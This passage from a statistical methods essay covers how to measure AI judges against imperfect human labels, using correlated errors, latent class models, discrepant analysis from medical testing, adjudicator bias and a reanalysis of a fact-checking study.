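The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.98% expected if their errors were independent.

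Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was 0.39 between companies and 0.44 within one, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46. Dawid and Skene's method, which is meant to give more reliable judges more weight, got 70.7% of the labels right, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. On another of Kohli's datasets, it did slightly better than the majority vote.

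Kohli also estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many effective votes, between 4.0 and 5.8. This comparison favours people because it defines an error as a departure from the majority of 100 people. A misconception that most people share therefore doesn't count as a human error, while judges that avoid it all seem to be wrong together. But Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired replies whose correct choices don't come from such a vote, and again found about two effective votes. The use of human majorities therefore can't be the only reason the judges have so few effective votes.

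Newer judges are more accurate but seem to share more of their remaining errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from a newer version of RewardBench. Each model judged 91 to 93% of the pairs correctly, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

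Part of that correlation could come from mistakes in the benchmark. A wrong reference label counts against all the judges that get the item right, so they appear to err together. If several judges err independently, each matches the reference 92% of the time, and the reference is wrong on 4% of the items, the judges' apparent errors will correlate at about 0.43. Hossain and colleagues tested how random mistakes in the reference affected ten less accurate judges and found a small effect. But those judges disagreed with the reference on 37% of items, so a few wrong labels made less difference.

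The number of effective votes describes only how much the panel's average error rate varies. Hossain and colleagues note that it doesn't mean two or three judges could replace the panel. But it does matter for significance tests. On samples of 100 pairs, they compared a test that treats every vote as a separate observation with one that treats every pair as a single observation. In up to 28% of the samples, only the test that counted votes found a significant difference. A study with several judges should therefore calculate its confidence intervals by resampling items, not votes.

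### Allow for the dependence, or for not knowing it

Some newer methods model the shared errors directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a model from physics in which the probability of a set of votes *J*, given the true label *y*, is proportional to:

exp(Σ *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σ *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ)

Each *J*ⱼ is 1 if judge *j* votes "yes" and 0 otherwise. The term *h*ⱼ reflects how readily that judge votes "yes", and *W*ⱼₖ reflects how strongly judges *j* and *k* tend to vote "yes" together. Both can depend on *y*. If every *W* is zero, the errors are independent and the model reduces to the usual one.

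Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the model to ten judges' votes without true labels, and then checked the combined labels:

| Task | With dependence | Independence model |
|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 91% | 82% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 79% | 69% |
| Is a summary correct? | 80% | 74% |

These gains are much larger than any Kohli found from established methods, and they show that the pattern of shared errors can carry useful information. But they are evidence about the combined labels, not about the estimated error rates of single judges. For toxicity, the "true" label was again the view of at least half the annotators, so a model that predicts this view well could still overrate a judge like G.

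Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, take a Bayesian approach to the related problem of ranking AI models from judges' scores alone. If a judge scores each answer only as pass or fail, has the same error rates for every model and does better than chance, its ranking is right given enough data, because the share of answers it passes rises with the share that deserve to pass. With three or more score levels, this no longer holds in general, because two different sets of error rates can fit the same scores but rank the models in opposite orders.

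Vossler and colleagues therefore assign prior probabilities to how good the judges are and how much their behaviour varies between models, then change those priors to see whether the ranking changes. The ranking hardly changed on three of five benchmarks. On the other two, MMLU Pro and Omni-MATH, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77 and 0.86. Their 95% intervals were wider than those from resampling the questions, and their actual coverage was closer to 95%. On the science benchmark GPQA, they contained a model's true rank 89% of the time, compared with 56% for resampling.

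The same kind of analysis works for a comparison between a judge and two humans. Take the solvable case again, with agreement of 78% between the judge and each human and 68% between the humans. Assume that the humans' errors are independent of each other, so that they are 80% accurate, and vary the correlation between the judge's errors and each human's:

| Correlation between the judge's errors and a human's | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
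|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 97% | 93% | 88% | 81% | 73% |

A correlation of just over 0.3 between the judge's errors and a person's is enough to erase the judge's lead. In their main results for leading models, Kohli and Hossain et al. both report stronger correlations than that between the errors of different AI judges. The correlation between a judge's errors and a person's may be lower, but a judge that learned from human labels could easily have picked up some of the raters' mistakes. A paper that reports the 97% should also report the other figures in that row.

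### Design the study so that the estimates mean something

Using populations with different prevalence adds facts without adding raters. A study could have the same judge and human label ordinary replies and replies to prompts that testers wrote to provoke unsafe behaviour. But the method also needs what *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists among its assumptions, that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations. Provoked replies may be more blatantly unsafe and so easier to catch. Suppose that the judge and the human each catch 90% of the unsafe replies in the provoked set but only 60% in the ordinary one, with independent errors. Hui and Walter's equations then give:

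| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence in ordinary replies | 10% | 4% |
| Prevalence in provoked replies | 50% | 47% |
| Sensitivity on ordinary replies | 60% | 92% |
| Sensitivity on provoked replies | 90% | 92% |
| Specificity | 95% | 93% |

The estimates reproduce both tables of labels perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the data. It's safer to choose populations that differ in how common unsafe replies are but not in how hard they are to recognise, for example the outputs of two versions of a chatbot on the same prompts. A third population would give nine facts for seven unknowns, leaving two facts to test the assumptions.

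Researchers can also add a different kind of rater. If a judge and several people read a piece of code to decide whether it is safe, they may all overlook the same flaw. A program that judges the code by running it is less likely to share that mistake. The extra rater doesn't have to be very accurate, because the model can estimate its error rates along with everyone else's. However, a weak rater makes all the estimates less precise.

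Using a model from another company is a much smaller change. Mixing strong and weak judges may do more to make errors independent. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the errors of leading models and small open-weight ones correlated at only 0.07, and adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best.

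The most reliable way to improve the estimates is to obtain true labels for a small random sample. According to the NIH summary, Albert and Dodd found in a follow-up paper that having gold standard results for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. Their models use true labels where they exist and treat the rest as latent.

For judge G, 100 true labels would give an accuracy of about 80%, with a margin of error of eight points, which is enough to reject the estimate of 99%. Its real lead over one human is only three points, so a study using a random sample would need about 1,100 true labels to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

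## Settle the disagreements with evidence that favours neither side

If a researcher only wants to know whether judge G or the human is right more often, they need true labels just for the replies the two label differently, which are 13% of the 1,100, or about 143. On the other 87%, the judge and the human are either both right or both wrong, so those replies contribute nothing to the judge's three-point lead.

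Glasziou and colleagues apply the same idea to the question of when a new medical test should replace the reference standard. They offer three principles:

1. Look at the cases where the new test and the current one disagree.
2. Settle those cases with a fair umpire, which can make mistakes as long as it favours neither test.
3. Look widely for umpires. They include later consequences, such as a patient's prognosis or response to treatment, as well as exposure to a cause of the disease and the results of other tests.

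What later happens to patients can serve as evidence when two medical tests disagree. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, which doctors measure in the blood. *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women* compared two troponin tests using a modified version of this method. The researchers sorted patients into four groups by whether each test indicated a heart attack. They then used hospital and death records to compare how many in each group had another heart attack or died within 12 months.

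Suppose that 20% of patients flagged by both tests have another heart attack or die within the year, compared with 4% of those flagged by neither and 16% of those flagged only by the new test. Then about (16 − 4) / (20 − 4), or three quarters, of the patients flagged only by the new test had probably had a heart attack. The outcome is weak evidence about any one patient, because most people who have a heart attack survive the next year without another, but the rates can still distinguish the groups.

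This calculation assumes that the heart attacks found only by the new test are as dangerous as the ones both tests find, and that treatment doesn't differ between the groups. If doctors saw only the old test's results, patients flagged only by the new test would go untreated and might do worse for that reason, which would bias the comparison of outcomes towards the new test.

Medicine still has no formal guidance on replacing a reference standard. In August 2026, White, Langendam and colleagues, in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that described how to establish a new one. Seven were about methods and six applied them to particular conditions. The studies covered three themes: showing that the current reference is imperfect, comparing the candidates, and deciding whether to accept one. White and colleagues turn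 these into a workflow with four steps:

1. Define what the reference standard is for, such as clinical care or research.
2. Recognise when the current one is imperfect.
3. Compare the possible new tests.
4. Decide whether adopting one will improve patients' care.

Five of the six applied studies built a composite reference, which carries the risks described earlier. The workflow's last step corresponds to claim 4, about better decisions.

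### Why the disagreements are enough

Suppose an AI judge and a human comparator label the same 1,000 items safe or unsafe and disagree on 150. Because there are only two possible labels, either the judge or the human is right about each disputed item, but not both. An umpire sides with the judge on 95 and with the human on 55.

Let *R* be the number of items on which both are right. The judge then has *R* + 95 correct labels and the human has *R* + 55. *R* cancels when we subtract, so the judge leads by 40 items in 1,000, or 4 percentage points. Shared mistakes, which spoiled the corrections and the latent class estimates, do not affect this lead.

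If *W*ⱼ is the number of disputed items that the judge wins, *W*ₕ the number that the human wins, and *N* the number of all items, then:

lead = (*W*ⱼ − *W*ₕ) / *N*

standard error = √(*W*ⱼ + *W*ₕ − (*W*ⱼ − *W*ₕ)² / *N*) / *N*

The standard error here is 1.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 6.4 points. If the umpire is too expensive to use on all 150 items, checking a random sample of them also works but gives a less precise estimate. If 60 are checked and the judge wins 38 of them, the estimated lead is still 4 points, but the interval runs from about 0.3 to 7.7.

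With more than two labels, both sides can be wrong about a disputed item, which then counts for neither.

*A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* compared a new DNA test for sexually transmitted infections with existing tests on 313 specimens. The researchers ran a third DNA test on 52 specimens where the results differed. Its result matched the new test on 34 and the existing tests on 18, which gives the new test a lead of 16 specimens, or about 5 percentage points across all 313.

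The new test did better overall but worse on chlamydia. It had missed 16 specimens that the existing tests had labelled positive, and the third test agreed with the existing tests on 10 of them. A study of an AI judge should likewise count wins separately for each kind of harm, since a judge could do better than the raters on insults and worse on medical advice. The third test also used the same DNA preparation, so it couldn't detect a fault in the preparation.

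### How an umpire can create a lead

An umpire that makes random mistakes makes the judge's lead look smaller than it is. Suppose the umpire picks the wrong side in 20% of disputes, whoever is right. If the judge is right on *w* of the 150 disputed items, the umpire sides with the judge on an average of 0.8*w* + 0.2(150 − *w*). Setting this equal to 95, the number of disputes in which the umpire sided with the judge, gives a *w* of about 108.3. The human is then right on about 41.7, and the estimated lead is 6.7 points instead of 4.

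Bias is worse because it can create a lead where none exists. Suppose the judge and the human are each right on 75 disputed items. The adjudicators, who settle the disputes, read the judge's written explanation, and it persuades them in 30% of the cases the judge got wrong. This adds 22.5 wins to the judge's total, so it wins 97.5 to 52.5 and seems to lead by 4.5 points.

| Umpire | True wins, judge to human | Recorded wins | True lead | Recorded lead |
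|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 95 to 55 | 95 to 55 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Wrong in 20% of disputes, at random | 108.3 to 41.7 | 95 to 55 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Sides with the judge on 30% of its mistakes | 75 to 75 | 97.5 to 52.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

One formula covers all three rows. Let *u*ⱼ be how often the umpire sides with the judge when the judge is wrong, and *u*ₕ how often it sides with the human when the human is wrong. Then:

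recorded lead = [*W*ⱼ(1 − 2*u*ₕ) − *W*ₕ(1 − 2*u*ⱼ)] / *N*

The umpire is fair if *u*ⱼ and *u*ₕ are equal, and useful if they are also below 0.5. When neither side is truly ahead, the false lead equals (*u*ⱼ − *u*ₕ) times the share of items in dispute. If the judge and the human disagree on 40% of items, the same persuasive explanations would create a false lead of 12 points.

If adjudicators never wrongly side with the human, then by the formula they need to side with the judge on only about 27% of its mistakes to make a tie look like the original 95 to 55. A paper that reports a 4-point lead should therefore give some reason to think that its adjudicators wrongly side with the judge less often than that.

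### Choosing and blinding the adjudicators

Adjudicators shouldn't know which label came from the AI. If there are only two possible labels, the researcher can show adjudicators the item without either label and ask for a fresh decision. Mixing in some items on which the judge and the human agreed keeps adjudicators from knowing which items are in dispute.

The judge's explanation needs more care because it may contain relevant facts as well as persuasive writing. Suppose it includes the fact that a recommended dose exceeds the limit on the drug's label. Adjudicators who never learn this may make a worse decision. They can look up the label, or the researcher can give them the relevant evidence for both sides in the same format, without saying where it came from. A careful study could report the adjudicators' decisions from both before and after they see this evidence.

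Adjudicators also need more time or better evidence than the original raters had. Otherwise they are simply more raters, and they may share the raters' misconceptions. Take the earlier example in which 75% of people make the same mistake on a fifth of the replies and 90% of people are right on the rest. A perfect judge and one human would disagree on 230 of 1,000 replies, and the judge would be right every time. Now let another person from the same group settle the disputes:

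| | Disputed replies | Adjudicator sides with the judge | Adjudicator sides with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that most people get wrong | 150 | 37.5 | 112.5 |
| Other replies | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Total | 230 | 109.5 | 120.5 |

The perfect judge actually leads by 23 points but appears to trail by 1.1. Blinding would not help, because the adjudicator repeats the human's mistakes even without knowing which label is the human's. Using another AI model as the adjudicator would risk favouring the judge instead, since AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

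A strict adjudicator can also bias the result, and blinding doesn't prevent this. Suppose the judge says "unsafe" and the human says "safe" in 120 of 150 disputes, and the reverse in the other 30. Each side is right half the time in both groups. A strict adjudicator recognises every unsafe reply but also calls 20% of the safe ones unsafe. The judge therefore gains 12 wins in the larger group and loses 3 in the smaller one, which moves the total from 75–75 to 84–66. This gives the judge a false lead of 1.8 points, although it only flags replies more often and is no more accurate.

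Researchers can look for these biases by slipping in items whose answers they know. If the adjudicators call safe items unsafe more often than they call unsafe items safe, for example, the researchers can retrain them or correct the tally. The test items should be about as hard as the disputed ones, because adjudicators who do well on easy items may do badly on the cases that divided the judge and the human.

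### Discrepant analysis

Medical researchers have often settled the disagreements between a new test and a reference test, then used the results to estimate the new test's sensitivity and specificity, which the results can't support. In this method, called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution, they re-test only the cases on which the two tests disagree. They change the reference results that the re-test contradicts, assume that all the others are right, and measure the new test against this revised reference.

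Take the 1,000 items again, with a perfect umpire, and suppose that the judge and the human are both wrong on 60 of the 850 items on which they agree:

| | Judge | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 88.5% | 84.5% | 4 points |
| Accuracy after re-testing only the disagreements | 94.5% | 90.5% | 4 points |

The revised reference counts all 60 shared mistakes as correct. This adds six points to each score, so the difference between them is still right.

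The FDA calls discrepant resolution "a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference. In its example with 220 people, the new test and the older one disagree on nine. A reference standard shows that the new test is right on eight of these and the older test on one. In the revised table, the new test finds 45 of the 46 people counted as having the condition, so its sensitivity appears to be 97.8%, when it is actually 86.3%. The table wrongly counts six people whom both tests missed as healthy, and one healthy person whom both flagged as having the condition.

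Revising the reference on disputed items can only raise its agreement with the new test. The FDA points out that this would happen even if coin flips settled the disputes. In the example with 1,000 items, the judge starts with 85% agreement with the human labels. If coin flips settle the 150 disputes, about 75 human labels change to match the judge's, and agreement rises to about 92.5%, even though the flips give no evidence about which labels are correct.

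The FDA also says that resolving disagreements with a reference standard can show which test is right more often, but not how much more often. This is true of the ratio of their error rates and of populations with a different mix of healthy and sick people. The older test is wrong on eight disputed cases and the new test on one, but they make 15 and 8 errors in total when their shared mistakes are included. For these 220 people, though, the disputed cases are enough to calculate the difference in accuracy, which is (8 − 1) / 220, or 3.2 percentage points. The FDA's full table confirms this, with 212 correct results for the new test and 205 for the older one.

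A sharper disagreement concerns umpires that make mistakes. The FDA thinks such an umpire provides little or no usable information about a new test's performance, while Glasziou and colleagues accept one as long as it is fair. The formula for the recorded lead supports Glasziou and colleagues on the narrower question of which test is more accurate, but only if the researcher has good evidence that the umpire is fair. The FDA is right to be cautious about using such an umpire to estimate sensitivity and specificity.

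The practice was still used in *Accuracy and Agreement of a 45 mg Versus a 75 mg 13C-Urea Breath Test*, a 2026 trial that compared two doses of a breath test for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. The researchers considered it unethical to give everyone an endoscopy, so they sensibly made agreement between the doses their main outcome. But to estimate sensitivity and specificity, they used endoscopy only where the doses disagreed and presumed that both were right wherever they agreed, even though two doses of the same test seem especially likely to share mistakes.

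### Check some of the agreements too

A researcher who wants absolute figures must also check a random sample of the agreements. If an umpire finds 7 mistakes in 100 of the 850 agreed labels, the full 850 probably contain about 60, which puts the judge's accuracy near 88.5%. The small sample makes this figure uncertain by four or five points, but any error shifts the judge's and the human's accuracy equally, so it doesn't change the estimated lead.

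Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, work out the method for sensitivity and specificity. In their invented example, a new test and a reference test each classify 3,000 specimens. A perfect resolver then checks 200 specimens from each of the four possible combinations of results:

| New test, reference test | Specimens | Share truly positive |
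|---|---|---|
| Positive, positive | 1,800 | 95% |
| Positive, negative | 600 | 40% |
| Negative, positive | 200 | 15% |
| Negative, negative | 400 | 15% |

Multiplying each count by its share gives about 1,710, 240, 30 and 60 true positives. The new test found 1,950 of these 2,040, so its sensitivity is 95.6%, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. Its apparent sensitivity against the reference test was 90%, and discrepant analysis would give 98.6%. The method needs 800 checks, while Hawkins and colleagues calculate that applying the resolver to randomly chosen specimens would take about 1,450 checks for the same precision.

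The same figures show why accuracy alone is not enough to compare two tests. The new test is right in 410 of the 800 disputes and the reference in 390, so their accuracy differs by less than a percentage point. But the new test is ten points more sensitive (95.6% against 85.3%) and about 20 points less specific (53% against 73%). A study of an AI judge should therefore report how many disputes the judge gets right on truly unsafe items separately from how many it gets right on safe ones.

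Umemneku Chikere and colleagues consider sampling the agreements a promising change to discrepant analysis, but call for more research on whether it removes enough of the bias. It does if the resolver is perfect and the samples are random, but any mistakes the resolver makes carry over into the results.

Researchers can compare sensitivities with less checking when unsafe items are rare. *Comparative accuracy*, an article on comparing a new test with existing ones, notes that researchers don't always have to verify every result when the same patients take both tests. An umpire needs to check only the items that at least one side flagged. In the FDA's example, this means checking 49 people instead of 220. The new test found 44 true cases among them and the older test found 40, so the new test is 10% more sensitive in relative terms. Cases that both tests missed lower both sensitivities by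 the same factor, so they don't change the ratio.

### Umpires for AI judges

One option is for a researcher to plant a flaw, such as a bug in working code or a changed dose in a correct medical summary, and see whether the judge or the human finds it. This is similar to using a known exposure to settle disagreements in medicine, because the researcher knows what caused the fault. But the original may contain other flaws that nobody has noticed, so a flag on an apparently clean item isn't always a false alarm. Also, if an AI model plants the flaws, a related model acting as the judge may find them unusually easy to spot.

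For code and mathematics, a program can often check the answer. If an AI judge flags a function as failing on negative numbers and a person disagrees, running the function on negative numbers settles the disagreement. A failed check is strong evidence of a fault, but a passed one may mean only that the program didn't test the right input. An incomplete set of checks is therefore biased against the side that flags more faults, as a lenient adjudicator would be, unless someone keeps looking for faults in the disputed items that passed.

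Some labels are predictions that can be checked against later events. Latent tuberculosis, an infection without active disease, has no gold-standard test. *Comparing interferon-gamma release assays with tuberculin skin test* (Auguste, Tsertsvadze and colleagues, 2017) therefore compares tests by how well they predict who will later develop active tuberculosis. A company could similarly compare how well its judge and its raters predict which possibly fraudulent messages will lead to confirmed complaints.

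Such an outcome is fair only if the labels haven't changed it. If the company deletes every message its raters flag, none of those messages will lead to a complaint, and every flag will look like a false alarm. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, describe a trial design that avoids this problem. Everyone takes both tests, and researchers then randomise and follow up only the people whose results differ. A company could toss a coin for each disputed message to decide whether to act on the judge's label or the rater's. If following the judge rather than the rater leads to 8 fewer complaints per 100 disputed messages, and 15% of messages are in dispute, the company can expect 1.2 fewer complaints per 100 messages overall. This tests claim 4 directly, but it is unethical when a wrong label could cause serious harm.

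Expert adjudication is the most flexible option and the easiest to bias, but it can reveal errors in the benchmark itself when the experts can check every step. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, which experts contributed along with solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have got several wrong. The researchers re-examined these cases with the experts and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers in these cases were all right, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

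Astra was solving problems here rather than judging other models' outputs, but its disputes with the answer key have the same structure. Each dispute resolved in its favour put it two points further ahead of the original human solutions. Chandra and colleagues don't mention blinding, so the experts may have known Astra's answer and looked for an error that would explain it. But they were checking their own work, which people tend to defend, and a calculation can be redone line by line, so the evidence that Astra was right in these disputes is strong.

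The 98% score also assumes that Astra was right whenever its answer matched the expert's, because the paper describes re-examining only answers first marked wrong. The researchers chose problems whose answers are hard to guess, so two wrong answers are unlikely to match by chance. But some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so an expert and Astra could have made the same mistake. Checking a few of the matching answers would have tested this.

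### When the disagreement is about values

Adjudicators cannot settle a disagreement in which both sides have the facts right but differ over what is acceptable. If they choose a side anyway, they only add their own opinions. They need a third option, such as "both labels are defensible", so that the study can score those items against individual raters, as it would for other matters of opinion.

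Suppose that 30 of the 150 disputes turn out to be about values, for instance whether a joke about a religion is demeaning. When the adjudicators had to choose a side, they preferred the judge's label on 23 of the 30:

| | Judge wins | Human wins | Net wins for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes about facts | 72 | 48 | 24 |
| Disputes about values | 23 | 7 | 16 |
| All disputes | 95 | 55 | 40 |

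So 16 of the judge's 40 net wins came from having the same taste as the adjudicators. Only the other 24 can support claim 3, that the judge is right more often about a fact. To convert those 24 into a lead in accuracy, the researcher needs the number of factual items among the 1,000, and can estimate it from a sample of the agreements. If 800 are factual, the lead is 3 percentage points.

Some disputes come from an unclear policy. If a company's rule on regulated goods doesn't mention fireworks, the people responsible for the policy can decide whether it should cover them. The new wording can settle future cases, but it would be unfair to count it against a judge or rater who had only the old wording, so the disputed item should count as a tie. Chandra and colleagues did something similar with two physics problems that didn't fully specify their conventions, and accepted answers based on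 any convention the agents had used.

Adjudicators should sort the disputes into facts, policy and values before anyone reveals which labels came from the judge. Otherwise a researcher who wants the judge to win can reclassify its losses as differences of opinion. Reclassifying 20 of the judge's 48 factual losses would raise its net wins from 24 to 44.

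## Apply the checks to a published fact-checking comparison

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared Google DeepMind's AI fact-checker with several hundred people and found it more accurate than a typical human rater. This is claim 3, that the judge is right more often about a fact. The paper gives enough detail to run most of the checks from the earlier sections.

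The test set has 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, wrote in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote is the reference label.

The human raters in the comparison were 475 crowd workers from the recruitment site Prolific. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The raters could look things up online, and the analysis used an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

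The AI judge is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that learned from human-written demonstrations. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotes and reasons to a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs that broke the required format and took the most common verdict from the remaining runs, of which there were about 33. The judge's confidence is the share of those remaining runs that gave that verdict.

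### How the comparator changes the lead

| | Accuracy | AI judge's lead |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 87.7% | |
| Crowd raters, average of individuals | 75.1% | 12.6 points |
| Crowd raters, majority vote | 80.6% | 7.1 points |
| Practised raters, average of individuals | 82.7% | 5.0 points |
| Practised raters, majority vote | 85.8% | 1.9 points |

The practised raters came from the same pool in a later round, when many had done similar tasks before. Every row uses the same reference labels, and the crowd raters did not help make them, so the comparison avoids the mismatches described earlier. But the judge's lead ranges from 1.9 to 12.6 points, depending on which humans it is compared with. An appendix also gives the first crowd's majority vote as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, which would cut the judge's lead over that vote from 7.1 points to 3.0.

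The majority vote helped the first crowd less than one might expect. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 90% of the time, which is better than the AI judge. The real majority was only 5.5 points more accurate than the individuals, probably because many raters misjudged the same sentences. The judge's rater equivalence is therefore above five for this crowd, and it may be that no number of such raters would match the judge.

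The AI's verdict is also a majority vote, so its 12.6-point lead is an aggregate's lead over individual raters. Suppose 60% of the runs agree on a sentence, and the majority of runs is right 60.5% of the time on sentences like it. A single run is then right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.605 + 0.4 × 0.395). Jain and colleagues don't report the overall accuracy of single runs. A company can reasonably use the AI's majority verdict, since extra runs cost little, but it is then fairer to compare that verdict with the human majority.

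### What the study leaves open

The study omits an obvious comparison, between the AI judge and a trained fact-checker. The researchers already have three labels from trained fact-checkers for every sentence, so they could run a leave-one-out comparison like the alternative annotator test. Until someone does this, the study supports a claim about crowd raters but not about experts.

Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the reference labels by hand and found them very accurate, but don't give an error rate. Suppose 5% of the labels, or 96, are wrong. Wrong labels change the AI's lead only if the AI repeats more or fewer of them than the humans do. To erase the 7.1-point lead, the AI would have to repeat 68 more of the 96 wrong labels than the first crowd's majority did, which seems unlikely. But repeating 18 more than the practised majority did would erase the 1.9-point lead over that majority.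 The AI could easily share some habits with the people who made the labels, since it learned from other trained fact-checkers.

That smaller lead is also statistically uncertain. If the AI and the practised majority disagreed on 15% of the sentences, the 95% interval for the lead would run from about 0.2 to 3.6 points, even before allowing for the choice of raters. It would be worth paying for a fair umpire to review the disagreements.

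The scoring rules may also have favoured the AI. Crowd raters could answer "can't confidently assess", and the researchers counted this as wrong whatever the reference label was. If 4% of the ratings were abstentions, excluding them would raise the average rater's accuracy from 75.1% to 78.2%. The AI never abstained. If the researchers had treated its 280 least confident verdicts as abstentions and marked them wrong, its accuracy would have been 78.9%, below that of the first crowd's majority. This would be harsher than the scoring of the raters, who were told to avoid abstaining, but it shows how much the rule can affect the comparison.

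Raters could also choose "unsupported", which the analysis counts as "inaccurate". But under the task's definition, a claim is accurate if no reputable evidence contradicts it. A rater who found no evidence either way could therefore choose "unsupported", which sounds sensible, and be marked wrong. The AI's overall verdicts on these sentences were always "accurate" or "inaccurate".

The published figures give only accuracy, not sensitivity and specificity, so they don't show whether the AI catches more false sentences than people do or just raises fewer false alarms. The share of false sentences also matters. If 80% of the sentences were accurate, a judge that passed every sentence would nearly match the first crowd's majority. The researchers also counted tied votes as "inaccurate", which would tend to lower the majority's score if most sentences were accurate.

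Finally, the judge and the chatbot that wrote the sentences are both Gemini models. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns that a judge may give high scores to errors that its own model family systematically fails to recognise. Searching the web should reduce this risk. A test on sentences from another company's chatbot would show whether any risk remains.

### Send the uncertain sentences to people

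Even if the AI is more accurate on average, people may still be better on some of the sentences. Jain and colleagues tested this by keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and using the crowd's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. The middle column of this table follows from their other figures:

| | AI confident (1,638 sentences) | AI not confident (280) | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
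| AI judge | 92.4% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Crowd majority | 82.2% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI where confident, crowd elsewhere | 92.4% | 71.3% | 89.3% |

The crowd is seven points less accurate than the AI overall but eleven points more accurate on the sentences that are hardest for the AI. Sending those sentences to the crowd corrects about 30 more labels than it makes wrong and raises accuracy by 1.6 points. The gain depends on which sentences are sent, since sending 280 random ones to the same crowd would lower accuracy to about 86.7%.

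This is evidence for claim 4 (that using the judge leads to better decisions), and the best system here uses both the AI and people. At the first crowd's speed of about 25 ratings an hour, collecting 5.5 ratings for each of the 280 sentences would take about 61 hours, or two hours for each extra correct label. That much work may be worthwhile for medical advice but not for film trivia.

The 1.6-point gain may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure it. When someone tries many thresholds and keeps one of the best, part of its advantage is usually luck. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate data for setting the threshold. In their favour, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and the practised raters' votes gave 90.3% with the 0.62 threshold. But that later round reused the same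 sentences and AI verdicts, so it can't show whether the threshold would work as well on new ones. It would be better to choose the threshold on half of the sentences and measure the gain on the other half.

Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when raters could see the AI's search results and the quotes it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Some of this gain may come from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could join this one. Separate groups of raters who worked during the same period provide a cleaner comparison. On the 280 sentences, individual raters who saw the evidence were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for those without help. Among the practised raters, the evidence made no significant difference.

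Showing raters more of the AI's work could make them less accurate. Those who saw its reasoning and verdict were significantly less accurate than unassisted raters on the sentences it had got wrong. In the later round, the practised raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0% when they saw everything, including the AI's confidence. A company that routes hard cases to people should therefore be careful about showing them the judge's answer.

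### When the judge replaces people altogether

A company might still decide that 87.7% is good enough and drop the human raters. It would then be exposed to one judge's particular weaknesses, which can do serious damage even when average accuracy looks fine.

One of them is sensitivity to style. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models as judges of which of two replies was safer. The judges matched the majority vote of human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. The study then showed each judge a reply next to a copy that began with an apology for being unable to answer, then gave the same answer. The two are equally safe, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always preferred the copy with the apology.

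In a more realistic test, they added the apology to all of one chatbot's replies, and GPT-4 Turbo's preference rate for that chatbot changed by 15 percentage points. A developer could mistake such a change for an improvement in safety. A judge's agreement with people did not reliably predict this weakness. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement, at 71%, but strongly favoured apologies when comparing near-identical replies, while Command R Plus had only 62% agreement and was almost unaffected by them.

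Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer judges are better in some ways. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, asked five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which of two answers was better overall. For these models, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt did. The figure was 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

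But the newer judges still switched away from the better answer when it had an emotional tone, a fake citation or padding. Some of these switches may be good judgment, since several of the invented citations were implausible and the emotional rewrites may have made the answers less clear. The study also found that some emotional rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict while others changed almost none, so adding more AI judges might not help much.

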